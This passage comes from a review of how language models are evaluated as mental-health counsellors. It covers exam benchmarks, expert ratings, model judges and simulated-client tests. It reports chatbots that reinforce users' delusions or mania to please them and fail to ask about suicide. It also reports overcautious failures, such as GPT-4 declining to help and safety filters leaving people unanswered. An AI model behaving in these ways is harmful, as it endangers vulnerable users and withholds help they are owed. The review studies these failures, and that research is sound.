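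Neither correlation proves that alliance or empathy causes improvement. Clients who are already getting better may feel more warmly towards their therapists, and some clients are easier to empathise with than others. Studies that measure alliance early in therapy and control for earlier improvement partly address this problem.

Timothy Anderson and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing therapists away from their clients. In a 2009 study, they showed 25 therapists films of actors playing difficult clients, such as hostile or withdrawn ones. The film stopped at set points, and the therapist replied aloud as if in a session. Raters then scored the recorded replies on "facilitative interpersonal skills", including warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and verbal fluency.

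The 25 therapists worked at a university counselling centre, where their 1,141 clients completed a symptom questionnaire at each session. Clients improved more with therapists who had scored higher on the film task. Neither the therapists' self-reported social skills nor their theoretical orientation predicted their clients' outcomes. In a later study, Anderson and colleagues gave the film task to new trainees. Scores predicted the trainees' client outcomes more than a year later, mainly in short therapies.

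The study's sample of 25 therapists is small for comparing therapists, and raters may reward fluent speech as much as skill. Still, both measures concerned social skills, but only the film task, which made therapists use those skills, predicted how their clients fared. In Miller's pyramid, this task tests the "shows how" level.

Ratings of trainees at work have also given promising results. In one study, ratings of psychology trainees during their practicum explained more than 10% of the variance in clients' symptom change, equivalent to a correlation of at least 0.32. That is more than twice the share usually explained by all differences between therapists. Trainees may vary more than experienced therapists, which could partly explain the gap, but a result this strong needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

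### Why a low correlation is hard to read

Even if researchers compared counsellors' exam scores with their clients' outcomes, they should expect only a small correlation. If therapists account for 5% of the variance in outcomes, a perfect measure of a therapist's effectiveness would correlate with individual clients' outcomes at only √0.05, or about 0.22. If exam scores correlated with therapists' effectiveness at 0.30, a respectable result, they would correlate with individual clients' outcomes at about 0.30 × 0.22 = 0.07. A study with a few dozen therapists would probably fail to detect a correlation that small.

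Exam scores and the working alliance aren't directly comparable as predictors. A therapist has one exam score but a different alliance with each client, so alliance can reflect what the client brings to the relationship as well as the therapist's skill.

Another difficulty is restriction of range. As Kane noted, candidates who fail never get to practise, so researchers can't measure their clients' outcomes. Cutting off the lowest scores weakens the correlation, much as height would look unimportant in basketball to someone who studied only professional players. If *r* is the correlation among all candidates and *k* is the standard deviation of scores among those who passed, divided by the standard deviation among all candidates, the correlation that researchers will see is:

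*r*′ = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

Here is how much a correlation of 0.30 would shrink at three pass rates, if scores follow a normal distribution:

| Candidates who pass | *k* | Correlation among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 85% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 98% | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Mental health exams usually don't exclude enough low scorers to hide much of their predictive value, as an exam that half the candidates failed would. Caldwell reports that 992 people took California's clinical exam for family therapists in the first half of 2013. The pass rate was about 86% for first attempts, 74% for second attempts and just over half for later ones. At these rates, about 98% of candidates who keep trying will pass within three attempts. The exam therefore excludes few people, and the resulting restriction of range can't explain away a correlation near zero.

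Selection before the exam can hide even more of any link between scores and practice. Universities choose their students partly on academic ability, and weak students drop out or fail before they reach the exam. In Ortiz's follow-up, the 92 white participants with EPPP scores averaged 656, while most boards require 500. A sample of psychologists this far above the pass mark can't show how clients fare with someone who knows very little.

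Knowledge may also matter only up to a point. The exam could protect clients by screening out candidates with dangerous gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing the risks of alcohol withdrawal, even if scores above the pass mark don't predict better practice. Correlating scores with practice among licensed counsellors would not reveal this benefit, because they have all passed.

### From people to models

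The research on human clinicians gives little support for treating a model's pass like a person's. Nobody has established that a person's exam score predicts good counselling, so we can't infer from that research that a model's 94% does.

EPPP scores correlated more strongly with scores on a general academic test than with hours of clinical training. A language model is likely to be strong in the abilities that such tests reward, but it isn't clear that people with those abilities make better therapists.

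Knowledge can still prevent rare disasters, which average symptom scores are poor at detecting. A counsellor who mishandles one suicidal client in 200 could still have good results overall. The knowledge that prevents such mistakes is worth testing even if it has no visible effect on the average client. Caldwell proposes limiting licensing exams to law, ethics and crisis intervention because these have the clearest connection with public safety.

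A 5% share of the variance in outcomes is modest for a therapist with a few hundred clients, but it matters more for a model that talks to millions of people. If two widely used models differed as much as human therapists do, the choice between them could affect more people than any licensing board's decision about an individual. The human research suggests that developers would learn more about that difference by comparing the models' replies to a hostile or withdrawn client than from a small gap in their exam scores.

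## Expert ratings of models' written answers to clients

Researchers can give a language model a message from someone in difficulty and ask clinicians to score the model's reply. The model has to identify what matters in the message and word the reply itself. This tests the model at the "shows how" level of Miller's pyramid, though usually on only one reply.

### What a written reply can show about empathy

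An empathetic counsellor recognises what a client feels, puts that understanding into words and leaves the client feeling understood. A written reply is better evidence of some of these than of others.

Suppose a woman writes that her mother died in March and that everyone keeps telling her how strong she is. One writer replies that they are sorry and that this must be very hard. That is kind, but it would suit any bereaved person, so it hardly shows that the writer noticed anything about her. Another writer suggests that the praise may make it harder for her to fall apart in front of anyone, which is a guess at a feeling she didn't name. The guess may be wrong, and even if it is right, she may find it presumptuous from a stranger.

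Both replies clearly express sympathy, but a reader can tell whether the writer recognised the woman's feeling only if the reply is specific enough that it could be wrong. Only she can say whether she felt understood, and studies that use expert raters don't ask her. Expert ratings still have some value, because observers' ratings of human therapists' empathy predict how clients fare.

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

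### Models compared with therapists on a public forum

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions on 20 topics, including grief, parenting and domestic violence, from CounselChat, a website where therapists publicly answer anonymous questions. Each question had four answers: the therapist's answer with the most upvotes, and one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions and therapists' answers date from before 2022, so ChatGPT can't have written them.

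The researchers hired 100 mental health professionals in the United States through the freelancing site Upwork. Each professional rated all four answers to each of five questions, and each answer had five raters, for 2,000 ratings in total. The raters saw the answers in random order and didn't know that models had written any of them.

| Average rating | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Therapists |
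|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 4.29 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.76 | 2.72 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 4.63 | 3.46 | 3.50 | 3.29 |
| Factual consistency (1–4) | 3.70 | 3.53 | 3.52 | 2.92 |
| Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Ratings that flagged medical advice | 14% | 7% | 8% | 17% |

Empathy here means the answer shows "emotional attunement, compassion, or validation", so raters scored the expression of understanding. Specificity is how well the answer fits the person's situation, which is better evidence that the writer understood it. Toxicity includes dismissive and stigmatising language as well as outright abuse.

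Llama beat the therapists by 1.5 points on empathy and 1.7 on overall quality. The raters agreed well: Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.72 and 0.83 for the five scaled ratings. But Gemini's empathy score was almost the same as the therapists', so the result doesn't hold for models in general. GPT-4 may have lost marks because, in about a third of its answers, it declined to help and told the person to consult a professional.

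The raters flagged an answer for medical advice if it gave guidance that only a licensed professional should give. In most of the examples that Li and colleagues describe, the answer suggested techniques such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, but GPT-4 occasionally recommended particular types of antidepressant, which is a very different risk. The raters who spent the most time on the task also marked more sentences as medical advice, so the averages may be too low.

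The therapists' answers drew more flags for unauthorised advice than any model's, although Li and colleagues treat such advice as a notable safety risk of the models. The therapists were qualified to give it, but they had never assessed the people they advised. An exam question about the best treatment for panic attacks supplies a diagnosis, and the candidate earns a mark for naming the treatment. Naming the same treatment in a reply to a stranger who hasn't been assessed can be a fault.

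### Whether length and polish explain the ratings

These ratings do not prove that a model counsels better than a therapist, because the therapists were writing informally on a website, not working with a client. In a session, they could have asked a question before giving any advice. Forum readers also chose the therapists' answers by upvoting them, and readers may like answers that clinicians do not consider good practice.

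The models' style may also have raised their ratings. A language model easily produces a long, orderly reply without spelling mistakes, and a rater working through 20 answers may mistake thoroughness for care. The average ratings don't show whether an answer scored higher because it was more helpful or because it was longer or better edited. Researchers could test this by having an editor tidy up the therapists' answers without adding anything and cut the models' answers to the same length. If the gap in ratings then closed, it was probably mostly due to presentation.

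The results suggest that polished writing doesn't fully explain the ratings. Gemini also writes fluently, but its empathy score was level with the therapists' and 1.5 points below Llama's. The raters' written reasons also concerned substance. They faulted 47% of the therapists' low-rated answers for overgeneralising or making assumptions without enough context, and 36% for an inappropriate tone, such as a dismissive one. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4.1 sorted the reasons into categories. The length of the answers could still have affected the ratings.

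### Questions designed to provoke mistakes

Li and colleagues also tested how models fail. They picked six faults from the raters' comments, two for each model in the first study. Ten of the professionals then each wrote two realistic questions per fault, designed to elicit it. Nine models answered the 120 questions, and five other professionals checked the 1,080 replies for the targeted faults.

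| Model | Names a medication | Suggests a therapy technique | Speculates about symptoms | Judgmental | Apathetic | Unsupported assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 20% | 45% | 25% | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 85% | 60% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5% | 55% | 45% | 11% | 15% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 | 10% | 65% | 45% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
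| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 45% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 50% | 37% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 20% | 26% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 26% | 25% | 10% | 30% | 35% |

Naming medications, suggesting techniques and speculating about symptoms all overstep a professional boundary. The other three faults show a lack of warmth or open-mindedness. The boundary faults each appeared in an average of 64% of GPT-5's replies, and the other three in an average of 12%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the averages were 13% and 45%.

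The other models fall between them. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the two averages is about −0.93, so the models that overstepped most were nearly always the ones that treated people best. One explanation is that when a model engages closely with someone's problem, it says more that a clinician can object to. Training a model only to be warmer could therefore make it overstep more often.

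Each figure is based on only about 20 replies, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 47% on medication runs from about 27% to 68%. Because the professionals wrote the questions to provoke faults, the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

### Using a model as the judge

Expert ratings are slow to collect. The median professional in the main study spent 82 minutes on 20 answers, and developers release new models every few months. Many researchers therefore replace the human rater with a model judge, a language model that receives the client's message, the answer and the scoring rubric, and returns a score.

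Li and colleagues asked nine models to rate the answers that the 100 professionals had rated. Most of these judges gave ratings that were too favourable. They often gave models' answers perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency, and every judge gave every source the lowest possible toxicity score. Most judges missed all the sentences that at least two professionals had flagged as toxic or factually wrong, and caught only some of those flagged as medical advice.

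The paper says the judges also ranked the models differently from the professionals. Its main example is that every judge placed Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the professionals placed it below. But the professionals' averages were nearly tied, at 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4. The missed sentences are much stronger evidence against the judges.

The judges also did badly on the replies to the 120 provocative questions, even though they only had to say whether a reply contained one defined fault and the instructions included an example. Their accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%. The professionals had found the fault in about 26% of the replies, so a program that always answered "no fault" would have been right about 74% of the time.

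F1, which combines precision and recall, is a fairer measure here because that program would score zero on it. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.50, only slightly better than the score of about 0.42 from flagging every reply without reading it.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues had better results in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which used a judge to detect specific behaviours in conversations about health, learning, relationships and other subjects. The majority of their experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, meaning that agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. Such a judge is useful for comparing models over thousands of conversations, but the experts would have overruled it in one case in six.

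### Criteria written for a single conversation

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, gives the judge more help. Instead of rating a reply from 1 to 5, the judge checks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that particular conversation. As HLTH (2025) explains, the physicians also weighted each criterion by its importance. Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative points. The score for a reply is:

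score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Here is an invented set of criteria for the man who mentions that his daughter won't have to worry about him much longer and asks about the tax on giving her his car:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks directly whether he is thinking about suicide | +10 |
| Responds to his remark about his daughter | +5 |
| Says where he can get urgent help | +5 |
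| Answers the tax question correctly | +2 |
| Tells him that he has depression | −6 |

The positive points add up to 22. A friendly and correct answer about tax scores 2/22, or 0.09. A short reply that responds to the remark and asks about suicide, leaving the tax question for later, scores 15/22, or 0.68. A long reply that does everything on the list, including telling him that he has depression, scores 16/22, or 0.73.

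A judge can check fairly easily whether a reply asks about suicide, but a criterion for whether the question would make this man answer honestly is much harder to write. The scoring also favours long replies, because each extra point covered can earn marks and added length loses marks only if it brings in a mistake. In the example, the long reply scores higher than the short one despite an unfounded diagnosis, though many counsellors would prefer the short one.

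*Mindbench.ai* criticises HealthBench as a test of mental health support because few of its cases concern mental health and the clinicians who scored those were mostly from other fields. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, addressed part of this problem by separating out the relevant conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 screened all 5,000, and then a physician, a social worker and a professional counsellor, all licensed, selected 610. *HealthBench-Psych* keeps the original scoring criteria, so the objection about who wrote and applied them remains.

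The largest category is mental health around pregnancy and birth, with 112 conversations, followed by anxiety with 84 and psychiatric medication with 69. Only 19 are mainly about suicide or self-harm. A model could mishandle all 19 and lose at most about three points out of 100 from its average, unless penalties pushed its scores on them below zero.

Flathers and colleagues collected one reply per conversation from each of 20 models. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored every reply, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They also reported results for the 119 conversations that belong to OpenAI's harder version of the test. These are ten of the models:

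| Model | All 610 conversations | 119 hard conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.627 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.624 | 0.404 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.620 | 0.415 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.377 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 0.408 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.591 | 0.351 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.568 | 0.310 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.527 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.446 | 0.177 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.000 |

The top five models are statistically tied. Their scores are hardly comparable with the 94% that models reach on exam questions, because a reply can omit several things on a physician's list and still be good. Without scores for human counsellors' replies, we cannot tell whether a professional would score above or below 0.62.

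Claude Opus 5 returned no response in 10 conversations, mostly ones about psychiatric medication or from clinicians asking about patient care. Excluding these would raise its average score only slightly, to 0.631, but a person who had written about their medication would have received no answer.

The three judges disagreed about the order of only five to seven of the 190 pairs of models. They differed much more in how harshly they scored. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores about 0.12 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is more than the gap between the first model and the twelfth. Anyone setting a pass mark on this scale would therefore also have to specify which judge to use. Close agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, since the judges in CounselBench agreed that nothing was toxic.

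HealthBench-Psych may not measure anything specific to mental health. When GPT-4.1 judges both, the older models score about as well on these conversations as on HealthBench as a whole. GPT-4.1 itself scores 0.483 on HealthBench-Psych and 0.48 on HealthBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.499 and 0.52, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 0.125 and 0.16. One would expect such similar scores if the test mainly rewarded thorough answers to health questions of any kind.

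### A test from a company whose models take it

OpenAI has since worked with more than 80 licensed experts to develop an open benchmark of realistic mental health conversations, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). According to OpenAI, most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria fixed in advance, which left out everyday problems such as stress and difficult relationships.

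OpenAI's new test, MentalHealthBench, contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, an average of 4.3 per conversation, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written brief from a Chinese technology news site. The conversations range from non-urgent to emergency, and the experts came from 22 countries, according to the same brief. Because each conversation has its own criteria, the experts can ask for a referral in one case and patient listening in another.

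OpenAI has a conflict of interest because its own models take this test. It could, even unintentionally, favour criteria that its models already meet, and it can train new models on similar conversations. Working with outside clinicians reduces the risk of biased criteria but doesn't prevent such training.

The evidence on HealthBench is mildly reassuring. When Flathers and colleagues independently scored its mental health conversations, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest average under all three judges, including OpenAI's. After correcting for each judge's severity, the researchers also found no clear preference for models from the judge's own company. OpenAI had published the conversations and criteria, which allowed outsiders to run these checks but also makes it easier for any developer to train on the test.

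### Whether exam scores and reply ratings agree

A few models have both an exam score and a score for their written replies. The last column of this table averages each model's results across the six kinds of fault that CounselBench's provocative questions test for.

| Model | Exam score | Other rating of replies | Replies with the provoked fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5% (counselling) | 0.176 on HealthBench-Psych, last of 20 | 29% |
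| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% (counselling) | – | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% (counselling) | 4.29 out of 5 from professionals | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% (psychiatry) | – | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% (psychiatry) | 0.527 on HealthBench-Psych, 14th of 20 | – |

The counselling scores come from PsychCounsel-Bench and the psychiatry scores from the 100 questions that Çelik and colleagues used, so only scores from the same exam are comparable. There are too few models for a rank correlation to be informative.

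GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest example of a model that knows enough to pass an exam but replies poorly. It scored 82.5% on the exam, well above the 70% that Zeng counted as a pass and only 12 points behind GPT-4o. Yet its replies on HealthBench-Psych earned less than a fifth of the available points, and on the hard conversations its penalties equalled or exceeded the points it earned. Part of the problem may be short replies, which this kind of scoring marks down. But when professionals read its answers to the provocative questions meant to elicit apathy, they judged 70% of them apathetic, the worst result of the nine models.

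Exam scores are still of some use as a guide, however. In PsychEthicsBench, a larger and better-matched comparison than this table, models that did better on the multiple-choice questions also tended to do better on the open ones. But an ethical answer is not necessarily good counselling. MentalLLaMA's answers to those open questions were mostly ethical, yet it did so poorly on counselling questions in a pilot by Li and colleagues that they left it out of their main study.

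Exam scores and reply ratings probably agree best when the models differ greatly in ability. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, both knowledge and reply quality improved. Among the leading models the link is weaker. Flathers and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored below their immediate predecessors on mental health conversations, even though each model family had improved on general benchmarks. The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol was small enough that it may not be real, and some of the newer models may have scored lower simply because they write shorter replies.

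## Tests with simulated clients over whole conversations

Researchers who rate a single reply can't see how the client would have responded. A chatbot may ask the man with the car whether he is thinking about suicide, and he may laugh and go back to his tax question. What the chatbot does next matters at least as much as how well it worded the question. To test this, researchers use a simulated client, usually a second language model that plays someone seeking help and responds to the chatbot.

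### How a simulated session works

Most of these tests follow four steps:

1. Researchers write a profile of the client, usually with clinicians' help. It covers the person's age, circumstances and symptoms, and how openly they talk about them.
2. A model receives the profile as its instructions and plays the client.
3. The chatbot under test talks with the client, often for 20 turns or more. It sees neither the full profile nor the scoring rubric.
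4. A model judge scores the transcript. Clinicians score a sample of transcripts to check the judge.

Models need a lot of instruction to play clients well. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report in *VERA-MH* that their early simulated users wrote several correct paragraphs at a time, described their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers then told the model to match the character's way of writing and to leave if the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many simulated users then left, apparently out of frustration. In *Inside MindEval*, Pombal describes clients who came out as caricatures, such as an anxious lawyer who always sounded ominous. Giving each client a four-paragraph life story helped more than adding rules.

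Medical schools examine trainees in a similar way, with actors who learn a case and play it for one trainee after another while an assessor fills in a checklist. An actor can cry, look away or sit in silence, which a text-only model cannot. But a model can play the same client for dozens of chatbots, without anyone having to act suicidal for a day. Belli and colleagues decided against human role-players because of the cost and the ethical questions.

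### Skills that take several turns

Suppose a man tells a counsellor that he has been drinking more since his divorce. She asks what his evenings are like before offering any ways to cut down, and he jokes about his cooking. A few minutes later he mentions that his son no longer visits, and he stops joking. She stays on that subject and leaves the drinking for later. When she suggests that the drinking may be keeping his son away, he says "fine" and goes quiet. She says she didn't mean to blame him and asks how it sounded.

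The counsellor has asked before advising, noticed a change in the client, waited before raising a painful subject, challenged him, and repaired the misunderstanding that followed. Each of these depended on something he had said, or stopped saying, earlier in the conversation. An exam can test whether a candidate knows what to do after a rupture, but the candidate learns of the rupture from the question and doesn't have to notice it.

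Faults can also build up over a conversation. A single reassurance is usually harmless, but a model that reassures a client every time a problem comes up may be helping the client avoid it. Pombal lists this among the things a test of single replies misses.

### Ordinary therapy conversations

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Sword Health built with a team of clinical psychologists. The company, where Pombal works, was developing its own mental health models and needed a way to measure them. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 50 clients, about half of them with severe depression or anxiety. Twelve models each talked with every client for 20 turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

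All 12 models averaged below 4. These are seven of them, with three of the five criteria:

| Model | Average of all five | Ethical conduct | Relationship with the client | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.83 | 4.58 | 4.03 | 3.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.68 | 4.35 | 3.66 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5 | 3.60 | 4.51 | 3.62 | 2.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.43 | 4.18 | 3.55 | 2.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.35 | 4.01 | 3.44 | 2.68 |
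| GPT-oss-120B | 2.86 | 3.95 | 2.86 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.16 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 1.75 |

The communication score covers faults typical of language models, such as stock phrases of validation, constant apologies, long explanations and invented details. It was the lowest of the five scores for every model. When the researchers limited the models to four sentences per turn, the average score rose, so overlong replies were part of the problem.

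A score of 3 or 4 means "acceptable with notable limitations", and Pombal concludes that none of the models reached the standard of solid therapeutic work. But the psychologists wrote the scale so that even good human therapists would rarely score 5 or 6. A competent counsellor might also score about 4, and no human therapist took the test for comparison.

When the researchers extended the conversations to 40 turns, scores fell on every criterion. Scores were also slightly lower, by up to 5%, with severely depressed or anxious clients, who most need good help. One psychologist criticised a model for giving four options to a client with severe depression and little energy, because the choice could paralyse them. Another complained that a model kept clients in their comfort zone and avoided deeper work.

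These models' exam scores are a poor guide to how well they did with the simulated clients. Gemma 3 27B beat Gemma 3 12B by about three points on PsychCounsel-Bench, but the smaller model did slightly better with the clients. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored within two points of each other on the psychiatry questions that Çelik and colleagues used, and the one with the middle score came first with the simulated clients.

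To check the judge, four psychologists scored 60 conversations, in which three models had each talked with the same 20 clients. When the judge and the average psychologist compared two models' sessions with the same client, they agreed on which was better 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairs of psychologists agreed between 53% and 76% of the time, so the judge did about as well as another psychologist. This level of agreement is enough for comparing averages over 50 clients, but not for trusting the score of a single conversation.

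Sword Health is developing a specialised alternative to general chatbots, so it stands to gain if they do badly on the test. It has published the code, the prompts and the psychologists' ratings, so others can look for bias. The 12 models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

MindEval leaves out clients in immediate danger of harming themselves. Its researchers tried scoring how models handled crises, but the models all either behaved safely or refused to take part, so their scores hardly differed.

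### Conversations about suicide

Another health company, Spring Health, built VERA-MH to test how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Its judge assesses whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. For each conversation, it gives each of these five criteria one of four ratings, which include "best practice", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

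In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested an early version on 90 conversations. Three models each played ten clients, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were the chatbots. Six clinicians took turns as raters, with three rating each conversation. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha), and the model judge's agreement with their majority rating was 0.81.

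The clinicians' reasons for rating a conversation "high potential for harm" included these:

| What the chatbot did | Share of 270 ratings |
|---|---|
| Failed to notice signs of risk | 1.5% |
| Did not ask whether the person was suicidal or unsafe | 53.3% |
| Gave no specific crisis service that is open at all hours | 15.2% |
| Told the person they had a particular disorder | 10.0% |
| Shared information about possible suicide methods | 3.7% |

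The three chatbots almost always noticed the danger, but in more than half of the ratings they did not ask about it. The exam question about the man whose daughter won't have to worry about him lists asking directly as option B, so a model only has to select it. In conversation, a model can express concern, offer a helpline and move on without finding out whether the man has a plan for tonight. These figures combine all three chatbots, so they don't show how often GPT-4o failed to ask.

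The agreement of 0.77 is good for this field, although it may be too high because all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained together. Even so, in 63 comparisons, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm" for the same conversation. The rubric makes this likely because one serious fault is enough for the worst rating, and a clinician who doesn't see that fault may have no reason to mark the chatbot down.

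Belli and colleagues have since expanded the test to 100 clients, with up to 30 turns per conversation. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) reports meaningful differences between the major commercial models. The company gives each model 20 figures, one for each combination of question and rating, but no total. Models are hard to rank without a total, but a model also can't use a warm tone to compensate for failing to mention a helpline.

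### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in newer models in *DistressBench*, a test from the data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote its 718 conversations and the 6,901 criteria for judging the replies. The client's messages, usually three per conversation, are scripted and stay the same whatever the model says. The model therefore has to keep a conversation going, but cannot make the client calmer or angrier.

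Rein and colleagues tested 25 models and had a panel of three model judges mark only the last reply:

| What the criteria require | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
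| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did best where they only had to avoid saying something wrong. The very low score for disclaimers means less than it seems, because the model that drafted the criteria had to include a disclaimer criterion for every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of it.

The models recognised the crisis fully in 36,337 of the scored conversations. In 12,824 of these, or 35.3%, they missed at least one step that a clinician had specified for getting the person help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that the model named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77% of them and offered no route to human help at any point in only 5.5%. At that rate, models that fully recognised the crisis left the person without any such route about 2% of the time (0.353 × 0.055 = 0.019). More of the failures involved generic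 or incomplete guidance, or a helpline that the model had mentioned earlier but did not repeat in its last reply.

Two per cent is still a lot of people if millions use the model. OpenAI has estimated that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, according to Belli and colleagues. But the rate on clinicians' scripts may not hold for those conversations.

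Urgency made little difference to scores, which were 70.0% when the person was planning self-harm and 71.9% when they were already acting on it. One model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which the person became more and more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

Rein and colleagues also tried to find out why models left things out. They showed each model its own failed reply next to one that met the criterion and asked which was the better message to send. Separately, they showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it. Weighted by importance, in 85% of the failures the model hadn't chosen the reply that met the criterion as the better message, but could identify that reply when shown the criterion. In only 4.1%, the model couldn't tell which reply met the criterion.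 The models therefore rarely failed because they didn't understand the criterion. They mostly had a different view of what makes a good reply, and on some points they may be right, since nobody has shown that every step on a clinician's list helps.

Style also affected these preferences. Models preferred the alternative 34% of the time when it came from another model, compared with about 10% when it came from a clinician.

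The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, compared with 71.4% for the median model. The clinicians' sample replies met 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria. Muse Spark also wrote the longest replies. Their median length was 747 words, which someone in crisis may not read in full, and a correction for length would move the model from first place to seventh. Muse Spark's developer, Meta, has owned almost half of Scale AI since 2025, which gives the company an interest in the result. A second panel, with three different judges, ranked the models in almost the same order.

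### Delusions, mania and GPT-4o

Every developer at least trains its models to be careful about suicide. But a person with a delusion may not seem distressed, and may want the chatbot's help with an exciting discovery. A model that favours pleasing its users will tend to agree with the delusion.

In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues compared the behaviour of models, including GPT-4o, with the guidelines that human therapists follow. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Larger and newer models did so too.

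In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published a much larger test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 variants of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. Language models then scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their chatbots.

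The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower, but old and new models can be compared fairly because they all faced the same users.

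Moore's finding about delusions is therefore out of date for the best models, though not for all of them, since 36% is still more than one conversation in three. One of the changes behind the improvement was an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it reduced the responses that fell short of the company's own standards for sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It is harder to say whether models have become less prejudiced. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study found a judgmental or blaming statement in only one of 270 ratings, but they were looking at statements about the person in the conversation, while Moore and colleagues asked models about people with mental illness in general.

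Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found a similar divide between five chatbots, according to *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), a machine-written summary from the OECD. Futurism reports that the researchers gave the chatbots different amounts of earlier conversation with a delusional user, and rated GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 high in risk and low in safety. The safer models, Claude and GPT-5.2, grew more cautious as the conversation went on, according to 404 Media. Longer conversations therefore don't always make a model worse, although they lowered the scores in MindEval.

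GPT-4o scored highest on both counselling exam benchmarks, yet it reinforced delusions or mania in more than two thirds of Transluce's conversations. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times, so the exam researchers and Transluce may have tested different versions, but every version had textbook knowledge about psychosis.

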